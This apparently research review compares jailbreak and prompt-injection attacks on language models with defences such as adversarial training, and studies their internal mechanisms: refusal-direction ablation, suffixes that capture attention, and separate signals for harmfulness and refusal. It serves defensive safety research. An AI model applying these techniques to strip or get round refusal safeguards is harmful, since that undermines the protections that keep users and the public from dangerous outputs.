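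A little evidence about RR itself comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who took five successful conversations that they had conducted by hand and put each into a single message, including the model's earlier replies. The attacks generally still worked, which suggests that the accumulated text matters more than the division into turns. This isn't a practical shortcut, because an attacker would normally need to hold the conversation first to obtain those replies.

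Other comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks give mixed results. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that multi-turn attacks did clearly better on some models and clearly worse on others, although the sample was small and each prompt was run only once. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method may succeed more often because it has better prompts, a better rule for when to change direction, or more attempts. A fair test would give both versions the same number of messages to the target.

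### Stronger automated attacks on the same kinds of defence

Li and colleagues' combined automated result is an upper bound only for the six attacks they ran at default settings, though they describe it as an upper bound on automated success. Dékány and colleagues used a set of attacks that included TAP, PAP and human-written templates, and succeeded on 40.0% of behaviours against a released LAT version of Llama 3 8B, compared with 10.0% in Li and colleagues' study. The studies used different samples and judges, but the choice of attacks clearly matters.

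In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 defences and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. One attack uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better prompts, based on the scores its earlier prompts received. Against circuit breakers, this attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench behaviours they tried, a higher rate than the red-teamers achieved on RR.

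They also tested RPO, Zhou and colleagues' defensive string. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient-based attack 96%, even though RPO's training had included both suffixes and readable jailbreaks. This is a rare case where both kinds of attack were tested against the same defence.

Most of the other defences were meant to stop prompt injection (instructions hidden in what the model reads). A fixed set of attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against one of them, a specially trained model called Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96% with a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the prompts.

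The same study also included a public competition with over 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one participant succeeded. Some of the participants' advantage must come from their number, since hundreds of people with different ideas were competing against one algorithm. Comparing the search with a single participant given the same number of attempts would be more informative.

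### Deployed models in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, language models could match skilled people at writing some jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 93.0% of HarmBench behaviours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 91.0%. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that the most capable attacker models perform about as well as experienced red-teamers.

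The most recent comparison comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated attacker trained together with a varied group of defender models. The attacker earns a reward when its prompt injection works, and a defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. The attacker and defenders both keep changing, as the suffixes and model do in R2D2, but here a language model devises the attack strategies.

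Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote one attack without access to the target, and better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did best. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

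OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the same competition's scenarios, new GPT-Red attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, and none of the original human attacks worked. The human attacks were not in the training data, so this is consistent with training on machine-written injections also protecting against human-written ones. But there is no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks to compare it with.

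The human result is also easier to achieve, because GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, whereas the human attacks were fixed texts from an earlier competition. As with AttentionSwitch, old prompts can fail where new ones would succeed. Having skilled people attack GPT-5.6 directly would be a much better test.

GPT-5.6 also does worse on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red's most successful attacks out of training, along with some entire datasets and all agentic coding (programming in which the model uses tools on its own). When tested on this excluded material, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

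Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Wallace and colleagues report separate results for suffix search and semantic attacks on a deployed chatbot. OpenAI tested prompt injection but did not use suffix search, which Wallace and colleagues regard as a separate, complementary method. GPT-5.6's success against human attackers and GPT-Red therefore doesn't show that it resists suffixes. Human testers are unlikely to fill this gap, since *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* notes that they often miss the unnatural but effective inputs that a search with access to the model's weights can find.

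## What each kind of attack does inside the model

The success rates so far suggest that suffixes and persuasive rewrites get past refusal in different ways. Researchers can check this by examining the activations of an open-weight model. If the two attacks disturb different internal signals, that would help explain why training against one often leaves a model vulnerable to the other.

### Finding the refusal direction

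A token's activation at a given layer is a list of numbers, and so a point in a space with up to several thousand dimensions. Many researchers suspect that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that a point further along a direction expresses the concept more strongly. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal:

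1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Record the activations at every layer on the closing markers, the chat-template tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply.
2. For each layer and marker, subtract the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Each difference is a candidate direction.
3. Try out every candidate on a further 32 instructions of each kind. Keep the one that best turns refusal off when deleted and on when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

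The third step matters because harmful and harmless instructions differ in many ways, and the model may not use a given difference to decide whether to refuse. If $r$ is the chosen vector and $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, deletion and addition change an activation $x$ to

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = x + r.$$

Deletion applies at every layer and token, and addition only at the layer that the vector came from.

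The method worked on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer once the direction was removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga could be dangerous.

However, one direction doesn't account for all refusal. Without the direction, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 79.9% of HarmBench's standard behaviours with no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt.

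The "refusal direction" is also named for what it does, which may differ from what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for a concept such as "harm" or "danger". If so, an attack that suppresses it would make the model represent the request as harmless. If harm and refusal are separate signals, an attack could suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

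### How a suffix suppresses refusal

Arditi and colleagues found a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and added it to 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. As a control, they added random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly present at the last token before the reply, both without a suffix and with a random one. The working suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

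The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful instruction. With the working suffix, they attended mostly to the suffix and contributed much less to refusal.

Arditi and colleagues point out that they studied only one suffix on one very small model. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2 2B, each optimized for a single harmful request. Most also worked on more than 2% of 741 other requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

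Blocking the closing markers from attending to the suffix made nearly all of 1,000 previously successful attacks fail, even when the reply was forced to begin with "Sure". When the reply was given a whole affirmative opening, the block still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. A suffix must therefore do more than produce the opening that GCG optimizes for.

In the reverse experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues took failed attacks and replaced the attention output at the closing markers with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although the prompts hadn't changed.

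They also measured how much a suffix dominates what the last marker takes in. Let $Y_i$ be what token $i$ contributes to that marker through attention at a given layer, and $Y$ the sum of all such contributions. The dominance of a group of tokens $\mathcal{T}$ is

$$\hat{D}_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} Y_i,\; Y\right\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert_2^2}.$$

The scores of all tokens in the prompt add up to 1. In one example, the harmful request's contribution began shrinking at about layer 7, and a GCG suffix supplied most of the output from about layer 15 onward.

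Across 30 requests, GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix tested, which included random text, formatting instructions and a handcrafted jailbreak that orders the model to cooperate. So at least one readable attack relies much less on capturing attention, even though it also comes after the request.

Dominance also helps predict which suffixes work on many requests. Across 350 suffixes, dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62) with the share of requests on which a suffix worked. The relationship is moderate, so much of the variation must have other causes. The trend also held among attempts that the model refused, so dominance isn't simply a by-product of a successful attack.

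If suffixes work by capturing attention, weakening that attention should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the closing markers by 90%. The success rate of 1,500 GCG prompts fell from 60.0% to 9.3% on Gemma2 2B, to 16.3% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and to 23.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of usefulness fell by at most about two points.

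The prompts were fixed in advance, so new suffixes optimized against this defence might do better, as they did against AttentionSwitch. The test also covered only GCG, so it doesn't show whether the defence would stop readable attacks.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct, and compared the position of the last token of the user's instruction with that of the last token of the closing markers that follow it. Both positions are at or after the end of the request, so either could reflect all of it.

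When Zhao and colleagues removed the markers, the refusal rate for plain harmful requests fell from 100.0% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2.

The models normally refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the signal for harmfulness is hard to tell apart from the signal for refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the models' mistakes. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the models had accepted still resembled other harmful requests. At the last marker, they resembled harmless requests that the models had accepted. Harmless requests that the models had refused, such as a question about "strangling" financial options, showed the opposite pattern.

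This gives a score for each signal. Let $h^{l}$ be the activation at layer $l$ on the last token of the instruction, and let $\mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}$ be the average activations there for known examples. Over $L$ layers, the harmfulness score is

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^{l},\mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h^{l},\mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right],$$

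where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way. A positive score means that the request looks more like the harmful examples. The refusal score, $\Delta_{\text{refuse}}$, has the same form but uses the last marker and the averages for refused and accepted requests.

Zhao and colleagues also added each direction to the activations to test whether the model uses the two signals differently, which similarity alone wouldn't show. They gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether the instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". If both directions represented harm, both should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly".

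The comparison wasn't quite equal. The experiment added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because that direction had little effect when added only before the question. Still, the two directions are clearly distinct, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2.

### Suffixes, templates and persuasion compared

Zhao and colleagues used these scores to compare GCG suffixes, jailbreak templates and persuasive rewrites like those in PAP. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewrites could make the harmfulness score negative too, indicating that the model represented the request as harmless.

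They also built a detector that flags any prompt with a positive harmfulness score. For each model, the table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector flagged.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Suffixes barely change the harmfulness signal in any of the three models. The same is true of templates in two of them, but in Qwen2 nearly half of the successful templates register as harmless, a larger share than for persuasion. Persuasion hides the harm most often in Llama 2, in about three cases out of five.

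The detector isn't simply flagging everything. It correctly passed between 78.5% and 100.0% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused.

The suffix result may also reconcile two findings. Arditi and colleagues noted that their own finding seemed to conflict with earlier work, which had found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

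The persuasion figures are harder to interpret because the detector does poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In a separate test on a content-moderation dataset, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught only 20% to 53% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the same category raised this to at least 83%. A persuasive rewrite may therefore get a low score partly because it is written differently from the plain requests used to build the detector.

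Persuasion is also not especially hard to detect on Llama 3 and Qwen2. The detector flagged it more often than the plain harmful requests that the models had accepted, of which it caught only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. Some of those requests may be so mild that they barely register as harmful in the models, with or without a disguise.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by another method, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Among the features that affect refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they distinguished "refusal features", which are common to seven categories of harm, from "harm features", which are specific to certain categories.

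The harm features appear to drive the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features cut refusal-feature activity by about half on both models, while suppressing a much larger set of random features cut it by 5% on Gemma and 19% on Llama. The two signals are separate but connected, which fits the finding that refusals usually follow harmfulness.

Yeo and colleagues then took disguised requests from WildJailbreak, had GPT-4o turn them back into plain ones, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version. The table shows how much weaker each set of features was in the disguised version:

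| Disguised request | Gemma: refusal | Gemma: harm | Llama: refusal | Llama: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model complied | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Model refused | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

On both models, successful disguises weakened the refusal features more than the harm features. They also halved the harm features on Gemma but barely changed them on Llama. The same disguise can therefore interfere with harm detection in one model and mainly suppress refusal in another, so semantic jailbreaks probably don't share one mechanism.

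Readable attacks can also suppress refusal. Yeo and colleagues couldn't get GCG to work on their models, so they tested readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These cut the activity of the refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama.

### Why probes trained on some attacks miss others

These results rely on a few average directions. A more open-ended approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper (2024) trained probes to predict, before the model began its reply, whether a jailbreak would succeed. Their dataset has 10,800 prompts, made from 300 harmful requests that each appear in plain form and in 35 attack formats, including GCG, AutoDAN and persona templates.

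The probes did well on attack types in their training data. On Gemma 7B, a linear probe was right 93% of the time and a small neural network 87%. But accuracy fell sharply when Kirch and colleagues tested probes on an attack type left out of training. Across five models and ten left-out attacks, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

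They concluded that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Alternatively, the probes may have partly learned to recognize the attack types. On Gemma, one attack succeeded 83% of the time and the median attack 4%, so a probe that only identified the attack could often predict the outcome. Such a probe would have little basis for predicting the outcome of an unfamiliar attack. Gemma's activations cluster by attack type, which makes this explanation more plausible.

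The probes must have learned something relevant to the model's behaviour, though. When Kirch and colleagues shifted Gemma's activations towards what the neural-network probe associated with failed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 17% to 6%. Shifting them the other way raised the rate to 74%.

A probe's accuracy also depends on its inputs. Yeo and colleagues trained probes on plain requests and tested whether they could recognize disguised harmful requests that the model would answer. A probe on the raw activations recognized 52% of these on Gemma and 3% on Llama, while a probe on only the refusal features recognized 85% and 66%. The raw activations evidently contained a more general signal that the first probe missed. Kirch and colleagues likewise caution that their probes may have missed universal features.

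Because probes transfer poorly between attacks, a jailbreak monitor built from known attacks could easily miss a new one. This is much weaker evidence that adversarial training won't transfer, because a probe reads a fixed model, while training changes how the model responds. Attacks that look different early in processing may all have to suppress refusal later, and training could strengthen refusal there. Continuous adversarial training, for instance, protects against suffixes and most templates without training on either.

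### What this predicts about training

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, training could change either one. That suggests a prediction about transfer, although it is an interpretation of these studies and none of them tested it. Suppose a model refuses when the following score is positive:

$$r = g\,h - s + b$$

Here $h$ is how strongly the request registers as harmful, $g$ is how strongly that signal drives refusal, $s$ is how much the attack suppresses refusal, and $b$ is the model's general readiness to refuse. The numbers below are invented, with $b=-0.5$, and training doubles $g$ from 1 to 2:

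| Prompt | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ before training | $r$ after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Request with suffix | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Doubling $g$ restores refusal when the request has a suffix, because the model already represents the request as harmful. It has little effect on the persuasive rewrite, which produces hardly any harm signal to strengthen. Training that restores refusal of requests the model already represents as harmful should therefore help against suffixes and templates that leave $h$ high, but less against persuasion.

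Training on rewrites might instead raise $h$ for persuasive requests, which would fix the third row but leave the second unchanged. Raising $b$ would help against every kind of attack, but would also make the model refuse harmless requests.

A result from Zhao and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning changes $g$ more easily than $h$. After they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed. However, this training pushed the models towards compliance, and adversarial training, which pushes them towards refusal, may not affect $g$ and $h$ in the same way.

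Many of the behavioural results fit the prediction. R2D2 and continuous adversarial training both use harmful requests in their original wording, and both protect much better against suffixes and templates than against TAP. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse plain requests, GCG succeeded less often and PAIR more often. PAP-AT, which is trained on persuasive rewrites, has the opposite weakness.

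It could also explain why keeping the request's wording seemed to matter so much for R2D2. An attack that leaves the request intact usually leaves the harm signal intact, and the trained model can act on that signal. But these results were already known, so their agreement with the prediction is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

Other results fit poorly:

- Training AttentionSwitch on plain requests reduced the success of newly written PAIR prompts about as much as that of new GCG suffixes. PAT, which trained only on suffixes, also protected almost equally against both.
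- CAPO training stopped PAIR on Phi-3-Mini without any rewrites, and over-refusal is a poor explanation.
- Persuasion training nearly eliminated template attacks on Qwen2.5 14B but did nothing against them on Mistral 7B. If templates mainly suppress refusal, it should have helped little on either model.
- Adding a suffix made R2D2 refuse some requests that it would otherwise have answered. The formula has no term for a model that treats strange text as a warning sign.

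Some of the results that don't fit may arise because PAIR doesn't rely on persuasion alone. Its role-play prompts may suppress refusal more than they hide harm, in which case stronger refusal would help against them. Zhao and colleagues measured PAP-style persuasion but not PAIR or TAP, so we can't tell from their figures whether this is so.

A much better test would measure the refusal and harmfulness scores of the same prompts before and after adversarial training. If the prediction is right, continuous adversarial training should raise the refusal score of prompts with suffixes but barely change their harmfulness score, while persuasion training should raise the harmfulness score of persuasive rewrites. If persuasion training raises only the refusal score, the model must be learning to refuse persuasive language without detecting the harm behind it.
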